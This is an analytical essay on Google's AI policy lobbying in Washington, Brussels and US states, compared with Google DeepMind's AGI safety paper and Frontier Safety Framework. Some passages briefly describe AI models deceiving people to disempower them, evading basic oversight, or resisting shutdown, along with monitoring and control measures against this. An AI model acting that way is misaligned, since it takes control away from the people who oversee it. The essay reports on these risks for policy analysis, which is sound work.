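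To address misuse, DeepMind's safety paper proposes that a developer first test whether a model has a dangerous capability. If it does, the developer trains it to refuse harmful requests, monitors how people use it, limits some functions to vetted users and protects the model's weights from theft. A separate team then tries to break these protections. For misalignment, the developer first tries to train a model with the right goals, using other AI systems to help people judge its work. In case this fails, the developer also restricts the model's access and monitors it closely, as it would an untrusted employee.

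Some passages seem odd given Google's decision two months earlier to drop its pledge on weapons and surveillance. Shah and colleagues named military applications as one of two settings where a mistake was most likely to cause severe harm, since competition could push armies to deploy AI despite the risks. They suggested banning AI from situations with extreme stakes as one remedy. Under structural risks, they mentioned that AI enables "unprecedented surveillance" and could help dictatorships last. They were clearly aware of the dangers that the deleted pledge had covered, but they were not protesting, since those passages did not discuss Google's own contracts or principles.

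### Governance and Legg's call for regulation

Shah and colleagues wrote that technical safety was "only half of the picture" and that governance was "equally if not more important". They left governance outside the paper's scope because it needed wider public involvement. They argued that it matters because a criminal can switch to a less secure model if one company blocks dangerous uses of its own, and because competition could push every company towards weaker precautions. They suggested broad agreement on standards and best practices but did not propose a law or an agency to secure it.

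DeepMind's authors did not always favour regulation. In the introduction, they warned that premature rules "can often backfire", and cited the deregulation of American airlines as a case where lighter rules brought economic benefits without making flying less safe. For most risks, they preferred to release a technology in stages, watch for problems, and then write rules aimed at the problems that occur. This passage is largely consistent with the filing by Walker's staff.

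But the authors argued that this approach fails for severe harm, because society can't wait for a catastrophe before deciding how to prevent one. They compared the situation with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had to rule out by calculation, before any test, the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They accepted that early precautions rest on thin evidence and may turn out to be wrong or unnecessary. They also wrote that society, not DeepMind, should decide which harms count as severe. Google's filing contains no comparable exception for harms that governments must prevent before they first occur.

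The accompanying post on DeepMind's website, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), was more explicit about governments. It called "a coordinated international approach to governance" critical and mentioned DeepMind's work with AI institutes on safety testing. Google (2025) promoted the paper on its corporate blog the next day as "our views on AGI safety and security", so it would be hard for the company to dismiss the paper later as the private opinion of a few researchers.

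Legg, DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, went further when he spoke to reporters. He said in Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* that AGI would be a very powerful technology that "can and should be regulated". He added that safety had become "a bad word in a certain political sphere", though not among researchers. Legg also leads DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, an internal group that recommends safety measures. He did not specify who should regulate AGI or which duties the rules should contain.

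Sundar Pichai had sounded quite different at the Paris summit in February, where he said "the biggest risk could be missing out". Legg was talking about AGI and Pichai about AI in general, so they could both be right. But a White House official who heard both would have had trouble telling how worried Google was.

### The two documents compared

| Point | Google's filing, March 2025 | DeepMind's paper and its launch, April 2025 | Result |
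|---|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Misuse and threats to national security, including weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks | Compatible on misuse. The filing is silent on misalignment and structural risks |
| Who should bear duties | Whoever controls each step. Developers are not responsible for misuse by customers | Every frontier developer should work to prevent severe misuse | Contradictory on misuse |
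| Whether duties bind | Voluntary tests, and direct intervention only where "demonstrably necessary" | Agreed standards, with no view on whether they should bind. Legg supports regulation | The paper is silent. Legg's statement is compatible |
| Level of government | Federal law over state law, with allies accepting home-government tests | No level in the paper. International coordination in the launch post | Compatible |

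Google's filing and DeepMind's safety paper agree more on misuse than their tone suggests. Google treated biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as real risks and asked the government to test for them, and DeepMind's researchers had much the same concerns. The documents partly overlap on mistakes, since Google acknowledged that AI in an emergency room is riskier than autocorrect. But the filing doesn't mention the risk that a model might pursue goals its developer didn't intend. "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" treats a version of this risk, in which a powerful model deceives people in order to disempower them, as the most concerning.

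The filing omits misalignment, but this does not mean Google denied the risk. Google may have thought the administration would ignore any document that mentioned AI deceiving its makers, and it did raise AGI as a national security matter. Still, a government that relied on the filing would have designed tests for what people might do with AI, and perhaps none for what AI might do by itself.

The two documents conflict more seriously over developers' duties. Google wrote that developers should not "bear responsibility" for misuse by customers. It used "responsibility" to cover more than legal liability, because elsewhere in the same passage it referred to responsibility "and any associated liability". In the DeepMind paper, preventing severe misuse is largely the developer's job, and the plan works only if every frontier developer does it.

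In the filing, Google requested protection for developers whether or not they had taken reasonable precautions. Under its wording, a developer that had skipped every safeguard in the DeepMind paper would have the same protection as one that had adopted them all. Google can fairly answer that good engineering, the subject of the paper, is separate from the legal question in the filing. A carmaker can think that it ought to install good brakes without agreeing to pay for every crash. But this distinction would support a narrower request, such as protection limited to developers who had taken reasonable precautions.

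The two documents also differ on how much developers can see of their models' use. Google defended its position on liability partly by saying that developers often see little of what deployers do with their models. Shah and colleagues described monitoring systems that could examine a user's request, the model's reply, earlier conversations and background information about the user. They acknowledged that this monitoring costs money, slows the service and raises privacy concerns. Google's claim is true of open-weight models like Gemma, and partly true when users reach a model through another business. It is much less convincing for a frontier model that runs on Google's servers.

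It is harder to compare the two documents on whether the duties should be mandatory, because DeepMind's researchers mostly avoided the question. They suggested that AI companies could check customers' identities and noted that American law requires banks to do so, but they did not recommend a similar law for AI. They wrote about what developers "could" do, as the filing did when it discussed voluntary tests.

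Legg's statement comes closest to a call for binding rules, but it doesn't contradict the filing outright. Google was willing to accept regulation of specific applications, and a national framework for frontier models might have included some duties. But AGI is by definition useful for almost everything, so separate rules for medicine, banking and transport would be an odd way to regulate it. If Legg wanted rules for the underlying technology, his position would have conflicted with Google's objection to checkpoints on model development.

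The two documents' positions on which level of government should act differ mainly in what each omits. DeepMind's researchers did not discuss American states, and federal preemption of state laws is compatible with international coordination. Testing by a company's home government would also need an international agreement, which would limit what other governments could demand of Google. Google did not go as far as proposing an international body to check on national regulators, which was one option in Ho and Dafoe's 2023 paper.

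### DeepMind's absence from the filing

Google did not cite DeepMind's safety research in the filing or name anyone at DeepMind as an author. DeepMind appears once in the 14 footnotes, in the headline of a news story about its leaders' Nobel Prize in chemistry. Google used the story to show that AI could speed up science.

The April paper was not out yet when Google filed, but Google could have cited the Frontier Safety Framework, which DeepMind had updated only five weeks earlier and which was directly relevant to the request for guidelines on responsible scaling. Google did recommend SynthID, a watermarking tool that DeepMind developed, in the 2025 filing, but described it only as Google's. By 2026 Google had linked to the framework in its proposal for a frontier AI regulator, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*.

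This evidence doesn't rule out a DeepMind role in the text. The section on frontier AI mentions risk thresholds, tamper-proofing and responsible scaling, terms more common among safety researchers than trade lawyers. Someone on DeepMind's policy team may have drafted the section or commented on it, but a well-informed person in Walker's office could equally have written it alone. Companies don't usually credit individual staff in government filings, so the absence of names is weaker evidence than the omission of the framework.

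The DeepMind paper was surely not a reply to the filing either. Thirty authors could hardly have written 145 pages in three weeks, so most of the work must have happened before Walker's announcement. The acknowledgments list DeepMind colleagues who commented on a draft but not Walker, whom the 2023 paper had acknowledged. Perhaps nobody asked him, or he had little to add to a mainly technical document. Most likely, the two groups worked separately for different readers, and nobody was responsible for making the documents match.

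### The charge of inconsistency and Google's defence

In a talk that April, Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, accused the companies of hypocrisy. On podcasts, he argued, they warned of massive risks, while their lobbyists distracted Washington with minor issues, exaggerated the threat from China and tried to stop the states from acting. In *The White House AI Action Plan* (Brakel, 2025), he told researchers that they might not know what their own government relations teams were doing. He said that companies used the phrase "fragmented regulatory environment" as code for state laws, and Google used that exact phrase in its filing.

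Brakel attributed these tactics to the "corporate lobby teams" of DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft. This was imprecise about DeepMind, since the filing was Google's and no DeepMind employee's name is on it. His main point still holds, because a government doesn't much care which department of a company wrote to it. He also acknowledged that the companies were behaving as expected, given their duties to shareholders.

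Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, went through the filing point by point in *More on Various AI Action Plans* (2025). He liked the requests on energy and patents and called the filing "mostly Ordinary Decent Corporate Lobbying". But he thought preemption was "a total free pass", and he objected to Google's request for absolute immunity for misuse. He also saw "no signs that Demis can steer the ship" on the most important risks. That was an outsider's guess based on a document that doesn't mention Hassabis, but nothing in the filing suggests that Hassabis had much influence on it.

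Platformer explained that under the liability request, Google did not want to be held responsible if, for example, someone used a future Gemini to create a new pathogen. The newsletter also counted only one use of the word "safety" in Google's filing, in the request for benchmarks. That count is weak evidence. Anthropic used the word only in naming the government's AI Safety Institute, and it presented its own worries as matters of national security because it was writing to the same White House.

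Compared with some rivals, Google looks fairly moderate. Meyer found that OpenAI wanted a voluntary arrangement with the government that would override state laws, rather than federal legislation. Google was at least open to federal rules for particular uses of AI. Mowshowitz quoted one commentator who thought Google and Anthropic had both made much more significant suggestions than OpenAI. But Anthropic had asked for the AI Safety Institute, which was then facing deep cuts, to have a strong role in security testing. Google praised NIST, the institute's parent agency, without mentioning the institute.

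Google's argument for a single national approach deserves to be taken seriously. A frontier model is the same product in Texas and California, and the states were considering more than 700 AI bills at the time. Many would never have become law, but even a few inconsistent laws would make developers spend money on compliance that could have gone to better safeguards. Federal agencies also have knowledge of nuclear and biological weapons that state legislatures lack. Rules proportionate to risk make sense for most uses of AI, since tools like autocorrect don't need federal testing.

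Shah and colleagues would probably agree with much of this. They also warned about premature regulation, and wanted anyone considering safety measures that limit AI's benefits to weigh the downsides carefully. Their point that criminals would switch to the least secure model is also a good argument against leaving the rules to individual states, because a safeguard required in one state would do little if a developer elsewhere could ignore it.

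But that same point counts against voluntary rules, because the criminal can switch to a company that declines a voluntary test, whether it is in another state or the same one. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, a review of the DeepMind paper, Mowshowitz made a related objection about emergencies. He argued that somebody has to be able to raise the alarm when a model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, and that there will be "big pressures not to do it", so he wanted strong commitments in advance, including inside companies like Google. In March 2025 Google asked the government for a national framework without offering any such commitment in return.

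## The European code of practice and DeepMind's safety framework

In March 2025 Google asked the US government to stop foreign governments from demanding duplicate tests of AI models. On 30 July Kent Walker announced that Google would sign a European code of practice that requires it to test its most capable models for dangerous abilities before releasing them in the EU. Walker's office made the commitment, but DeepMind has to do most of the work, much of which its Frontier Safety Framework already covered.

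### How the code relates to the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires all companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to document those models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Article 55 adds duties for the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. They must assess and reduce that risk. The Act leaves much of the detail open, and the code of practice fills it in.

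The European Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft the code, and about 1,000 participants could comment, according to Euronews (2025). Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote DeepMind's 2023 paper on international institutions, chaired one of the working groups. The final text came out on 10 July 2025.

Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, while other companies must show this another way. Google therefore had the same legal duties whether or not Walker signed, and his decision mainly affected how it would prove compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed. Kroet (2025) reported that Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter and that Meta was the only American technology giant to have refused by the time of Google's announcement.

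### What the safety and security chapter requires

The chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has ten commitments. A developer starts by writing a framework for managing systemic risk. In it, the developer must define measurable tiers of dangerous capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, describe the precautions for each tier, and estimate when its models will reach the next one. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets an unredacted copy within five business days of the framework's approval.

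Before releasing a model, the developer has to examine four risks in every case:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers
- humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model.

A developer also has to look for other systemic risks, for instance to public mental health or democratic processes. The tests must be at least state of the art, and the drafters considered 20 business days appropriate for most of them. A developer that uses no outside evaluators has to justify this to the AI Office. If the risks are unacceptable after allowing for a safety margin, the developer cannot go ahead until it has reduced them.

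The developer then sends the AI Office a report on the model, with its reasons for judging the risks acceptable, the test results and at least five random samples from each relevant test. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim version.

After releasing a model, the company must give independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days. If its model contributes to a serious incident, the company must report it within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

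Samwald and colleagues also described how a large company should divide responsibility. A board committee or similar independent body oversees the process, and executives who run research or products manage the risks. A different executive, who runs neither, monitors them. Companies may use other arrangements, but this one counts as sufficient.

### Google's lobbying on the code

Walker spoke publicly for Google in Brussels, as he had in Washington. In February 2025, on the day the Paris AI summit opened, he called the draft code a "step in the wrong direction" in an interview with Politico. Haeck (2025) reported that criticism from Google and Meta had put the plan at risk. Nover reported in *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe* that Meta's Joel Kaplan complained of "unworkable and technically infeasible requirements". The US mission to the EU later sent the Commission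 a letter opposing the code.

The companies also lobbied the drafters privately. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, studied lobbying papers and conducted interviews, and concluded in April 2025 that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google among the companies that the two groups said had privileged access. Tech Policy Press's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* makes a similar complaint about the last stage of the drafting.

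These critics wanted a stricter code, so their word "weakened" should be read with some caution. But Google agreed with them about the direction of change. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, the company thanked the EU for the chance to comment and wrote that the final text came closer to Europe's "innovation and economic goals than where it began". DeepMind's specialists may well have helped with the technical comments, since they knew the tests best, but there is no public sign that they took a different position from Walker.

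Google had meanwhile joined Meta and others in urging regulators to postpone the AI Act by two years because its scope was uncertain, according to TechFinitive's *Google signs EU AI code despite concerns*. A group of 45 European companies, including Airbus and SAP, made a similar request. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* calculated that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025 on influencing EU technology rules. That sum covers much more than AI.

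### Walker's three reservations

Google signed the code in full, according to MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025). Walker still warned that the Act and the code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. His concerns were departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements that expose trade secrets.

The copyright complaint has little to do with the safety chapter. The complaint about approvals is harder to interpret, because under the code Google decides whether a model is safe enough and then reports its reasons, without having to wait for the AI Office's permission. Walker may have been worried about how officials would apply the rules, since he wrote of his hopes for the code "as applied".

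Walker's concern about trade secrets repeats an argument from the March filing to the White House. Under the European code, however, Google gives its unredacted documents to the AI Office, which must keep them confidential, and the public gets a summary. Walker had accepted this arrangement in Europe, although his staff had not suggested it in the filing.

He did not object to any of the four mandatory risks. His statement did not mention DeepMind or its framework, although DeepMind would have to run many of the tests.

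### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

DeepMind published the first version of its framework in May 2024, more than a year before Walker signed the code. Version 3.1, from April 2026, is the latest. It begins with what Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls Critical Capability Levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if nobody took precautions:

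- For weapons of mass destruction, the model helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale.
- In cyberattacks, it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to have the same result.
- For manipulation, it can substantially and systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google calls this threshold exploratory.
- In AI research there are two levels. At the lower one, the model has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. At the higher one, it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost.

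Version 3.1 added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is "significant" but not severe. One covers weapons of mass destruction. The other covers models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" that they would significantly undermine human control.

Google tests a new frontier model against these thresholds before its first external release. Evaluators give the model tools and extra computing power to see what a determined user could get out of it. They also set an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, because a model might otherwise cross that level between rounds of tests. If a model reaches the alert threshold, Google analyses the risk and draws up a response plan. The plan may only raise the alert threshold if the model still seems far from the critical level. Google gives later versions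 of a model a full assessment only if they are materially more capable.

When a model reaches a critical level, Google applies security and deployment measures. The security measures protect the model's weights from theft and get stricter as the danger grows. For deployment measures, such as monitoring a model's use, Google refers readers to DeepMind's April 2025 safety paper. Staff then write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

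Google can release the model only if an "appropriate governance function" accepts that argument. Google does not identify this body. The one-paragraph section on governance mentions "legal, compliance, and safety reviews with escalation procedures", but not Walker's AI Responsibility Council or Shane Legg's AGI Safety Council. Legal and compliance work belongs to Walker's department, so his staff probably have some part in the decision, but their role could range from advising to making the final decision.

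The framework's biggest weakness is that readers cannot tell who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis from the research group GovAI, raised this objection while praising the new lower thresholds and stronger security. A company can have a good process without publishing who makes the decisions, but the framework doesn't show whether DeepMind or global affairs would win an argument about a dangerous model.

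### Where the code asks for more

| Duty in the code | Google's framework, version 3.1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable tiers for the four mandatory risks | Thresholds for all four, but a vague one for loss of control | Mostly met |
| Tests before release | Assessment before the first external release and after material improvements | Mostly met |
| Yearly review of the framework | Review at least once a year | Met |
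| No further development, release or use while risks are unacceptable | Deployment safeguards required before release and some internal uses, but not for further development | Code asks for more |
| Outside evaluators, or a justification for having none | External experts "as needed" | Code asks for more |
| Estimates of when models will reach the next tier | None | Code asks for more |
| Reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Google will "aim to share" information about serious unmitigated risks with authorities | Code asks for more |
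| A clear division of responsibility for risk | A general assurance that one exists | Code asks for more |

The gaps in the table are not evidence that Google is breaking the code, because the company can publish a shortened framework and give the AI Office the rest, and test results belong in the separate report on each model. The AI Office may therefore know who approves a release.

One difference is harder to explain by the public text being shorter. Google can take rivals into account when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It reasons that its own release adds little danger if another public model is equally capable and has few safeguards. Samwald and colleagues allowed a similar comparison for security, exempting models less capable than one anybody can download. They did not list rivals' weak safeguards as a reason to accept the other risks, though developers write their own criteria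 and Google could try to defend this one. The reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every company uses it, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

The code has also influenced the framework. Google now promises to reassess the document if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its adequacy "has been materially undermined", which is nearly the same wording as in the code. The new paragraph on governance follows the code in referring to responsibilities "across all levels of the organization". Someone who knew the code evidently worked on version 3.1.

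GovAI's analyst noticed that the document now refers to "Google", where earlier versions had "Google DeepMind". Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate frameworks to meet their legal obligations, but Google appears to use the same document as both its voluntary safety plan and its evidence of legal compliance. DeepMind's researchers began it as a voluntary plan, but its legal role now gives Google's lawyers a reason to check every sentence.

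### The rules in December 2026

Companies got part of the delay they wanted. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The law did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. Duties for developers of those models had applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes and have a model withdrawn. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's annual turnover. Google has until August 2027 to bring models it released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

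The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit that small can't repeat many of a laboratory's tests, so it will depend heavily on what companies report.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. Google's public framework is particularly vague about outside evaluators. Virkkunen did not identify the recipients, and she had exempted some companies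 already in close contact with the Commission. Google did not immediately answer when asked whether it had received a request.

The Commission is also preparing for longer disputes. Under draft rules from October, each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period in which it can impose a fine, up to a limit of ten years, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026).

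### How the two offices depend on each other

Walker can sign a code for Google, but he depends on DeepMind to make its models safe to release. DeepMind had spent the previous year building thresholds and tests. Without them, signing would have committed Google to developing them under legal deadlines. Having them already probably made it easier for Google to sign without opting out of anything. DeepMind's researchers also had some influence over the company's position in Brussels, even if nobody consulted them, because Walker's office could safely promise only what they were able to do.

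Google's signature on the code in turn limits DeepMind. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the laboratory, cannot put a frontier model on the European market without preparing a report for the AI Office. If his researchers loosen a threshold in the safety framework, Google has to send the office the new text and explain what changed and why. A safety researcher who loses an argument with the product teams can now point to a legal duty, which was not possible when the framework was purely voluntary.

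The code may also help explain why Google decided in August 2026 to move about 90 responsibility staff from DeepMind to global affairs. The drafters wanted the executive who monitors risk to have no role in research or products, and Walker fits that description better than Kavukcuoglu. No report has connected the move with the code, and Google could have met the requirement by appointing a risk officer inside DeepMind. The drafters also wanted risk staff to be independent enough to make unbiased assessments, but they did not mention lobbying.

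Google now offers DeepMind's framework to other governments too, and linked to it in its June 2026 white paper on an American regulator. Building rules on methods that engineers have already tried is sensible, but it also lets a company help write the standard for judging its own models. The European code limits this by requiring Google to justify its thresholds to the AI Office. That check depends on the office's small staff knowing enough about frontier models to recognise a bad justification.

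## Google's lobbying on state AI bills and DeepMind employees' dissent

A year before Kent Walker agreed to test Google's models for the European Union, Google fought a California bill that would have required similar tests. Employees at several AI companies, including DeepMind, publicly supported the bill, but DeepMind's leaders seem to have said nothing about it. By 2026 Google was endorsing state AI bills after asking for changes to their text.

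### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill applied only to models trained with at least $100 million worth of computing power, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

Developers would have had to test whether those models could enable mass-casualty events, highly damaging cyberattacks or attacks on public infrastructure, or help someone make weapons of mass destruction. They would have had to send the results to the state, and lying about them would have been perjury, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) explains. Employees could have told the attorney general or labor commissioner about a model capable of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law.

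An early version of the bill also put duties on companies that supply computing power for training models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Google trains frontier models and rents out computing power, so that version would have covered it as both a developer and a supplier.

Google was familiar with the tests. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework first appeared the month the state Senate passed SB 1047, 32 to 1. The big difference was that Google could rewrite its framework, unlike a law, which California could have enforced. Wiener argued that promises weren't enough because nobody knew who would run these companies "in a year or five years", or what profit pressures they would face. Demis Hassabis handed over DeepMind's daily management about two years later.

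### Google's letter and the trade associations

Google wrote to lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". The Markup identifies Rob Sherman, a privacy executive, as the sender of Meta's letter but attributes Google's only to the company. The letter therefore shows Google's official position but not which office drafted it.

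The bill's opponents mostly talked about testing requirements and compliance costs for startups, a strange complaint about a bill with a $100 million threshold. Some made a better argument about open-source software. Startups build on models that larger companies release for free, and those companies might stop releasing them if they could be held responsible for what others did with the code.

In their letters, Google, Meta and Microsoft said little about the whistleblower protections, and Google declined to comment on them when The Markup asked. In June 2024, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google had called for stronger protection, arguing that existing law mainly covers reports of illegal acts and that many AI risks aren't yet illegal.

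The Chamber of Progress, a trade association that counts Google as a member, and a coalition of industry groups had already opposed the bill in April. In September another coalition asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, in a letter from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), to which Google also belongs. In that letter, *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024), the coalition objected to regulating "the development of technology itself, instead of the implementation and uses of it". Google made much the same argument in its March 2025 filing to the White House, when it opposed checkpoints on model development.

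Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying California's government in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). The total also covered dozens of other policies, so it is hard to say how much Google spent on state AI bills.

Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it and Anthropic came to favor it after changes to an earlier version, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*. Google's opposition was therefore a choice, since a company could evidently build frontier models and still accept a law like this one.

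### The employees' letter

On 9 September 2024, with the bill on Newsom's desk, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta issued a statement supporting it. They wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", as Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported.

The total is a poor measure of opinion at DeepMind because it covers four companies and includes people who had already left. A DeepMind researcher who signed while still employed there was publicly contradicting Google's letter, at much greater risk than a former employee.

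Google's wider workforce was not united on SB 1047 either. *Open Letter*, an opposing petition, asked Newsom to veto the bill, and at least one signatory listed Google as an employer. Former Google scientists were also divided. Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, once chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, opposed it.

Neither Hassabis nor Shane Legg is known to have taken a public position on SB 1047. Both had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and the bill was the most serious attempt so far by an American state to regulate such risks. Signing the statement didn't oblige them to support the bill. But their views would have carried weight, because they ran one of the leading laboratories and the governor was undecided, with well-known scientists lobbying him on both sides.

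### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored where a company used a model, so a recipe chatbot and a system that made critical decisions would have faced the same standards if they ran on the same large model.

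The first objection points towards a broader law, which Google was not asking for. The second is close to the coalition's complaint about regulating technology instead of its uses. Newsom also rejected the idea that California had no role in regulating AI's national security risks, and thought a California-only approach might be justified if Congress failed to act. Google got the result it wanted, but Newsom disagreed with an argument it would soon make to the White House.

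Google thanked Newsom after the veto, praised California's lead in "building responsible AI tools" and offered to help him and the federal government develop safeguards, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

One of the bill's sponsors, Economic Security California Action, blamed the "deep pocketed tech industry" for the veto in a statement quoted in a California State Senate press release. Google's letter probably contributed to the veto, but Newsom had other reasons to hesitate. Nancy Pelosi and other Democratic leaders in Congress had concerns about the bill, and he had publicly warned against over-regulation before it reached him.

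### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which relied more on disclosure. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state. When the California State Senate announced the bill's passage, it described the bill as writing into law the voluntary commitments that Google and others had already made.

This time, other groups argued publicly over the bill. In September 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed Anthropic as a supporter and the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opponents. CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. Google does not appear in the committee's summary of positions.

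By then legislators had cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. For models used only inside the company, developers would also give the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments instead of publishing them. The version that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed in July had included outside audits. The associations had pressed for changes and the bill became less demanding for developers, although Wiener also needed a text that Newsom would sign after the previous year's veto. Newsom signed it that September.

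In December, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which places similar duties on frontier developers. Google does not seem to have campaigned in its own name against either law, and nobody from DeepMind is known to have testified on them. Google had already asked the White House for federal preemption, which could have overridden both laws.

Google kept a lower profile on SB 53, perhaps because it found the bill tolerable, since DeepMind already published a framework, or because it preferred to let an association take the criticism. Walker's seat on TechNet's executive committee could give him influence over one of the groups asking for amendments. But associations have many members, and Google soon took a very different position from theirs on a bill in Hawaii.

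### The chatbot bills of 2026

In 2026 many states turned to the risks of conversational AI, especially for children. California had led the way in 2025 with two rival bills, which set off a "lobbying blitz", according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. Eleven states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026, according to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026). These laws typically make a chatbot disclose that it isn't human, require a procedure for users who mention suicide, and add protections for minors.

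In March, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined strikingly similar bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. They resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, but differed from it in three ways:

- All but Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service.
- They limited victims' ability to sue. In the most restrictive, only the state attorney general could enforce the rules.
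- They narrowed the circumstances in which a company had to treat a user as a child. In Hawaii it needed "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty".

Google had supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the exemptions or Google's part in writing them. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress said he had not seen a model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked through provisions with lawmakers.

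Similar wording makes coordination likely when the same exemptions appear in several states at once. It doesn't prove that Google wrote the bills, because state legislators often copy from one another. The evidence is better in Hawaii, where Google put its requests in writing.

### What Google asked Hawaii to change

Nahelani Parsons testified for Google in support of Hawaii's SB 3001 on 10 February 2026. The legislature published her statement in the same file as the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs' *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026). Parsons praised the bill's ban on points and similar rewards that keep children chatting, its disclosure rules, and its limits on sexual content and romantic personas. She then listed amendments, including these:

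| Google's request | The reason it gave |
|---|---|
| A reminder every three hours instead of every hour | California and New York already use that interval |
| Limit the rules to people with an account or profile | Companies can only meet the requirements when a user is logged in |
| Narrow the definition of a conversational AI service | It would otherwise cover AI inside products such as Google Maps and Google Docs |
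| Delete a clause on enforcement | It amounted to a private right of action, meaning that individuals could sue |
| Delay the law until a year after enactment | Companies need time to prepare |

Some of this is routine, since a company that operates in fifty states would naturally prefer the same reminder interval in all of them. Jefferson Public Radio (2026) reported that TechNet had raised a similar concern about Oregon's bill, which lawmakers then amended.

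The request about accounts is more troubling, because a teenager could avoid the protections by not logging in. A company knows less about users who aren't logged in, but its chatbot can still tell them that it is a machine.

The narrower definition was probably worth the most to Google. Google cited Maps, which uses AI to suggest places to visit, and Gemini summarising a long document in Docs. Hourly warnings would be silly in either case, but an exemption for any chatbot built into another product covers much more than those examples. People can have personal conversations with an assistant inside an email or word-processing program, and Google has many more such products than a startup does.

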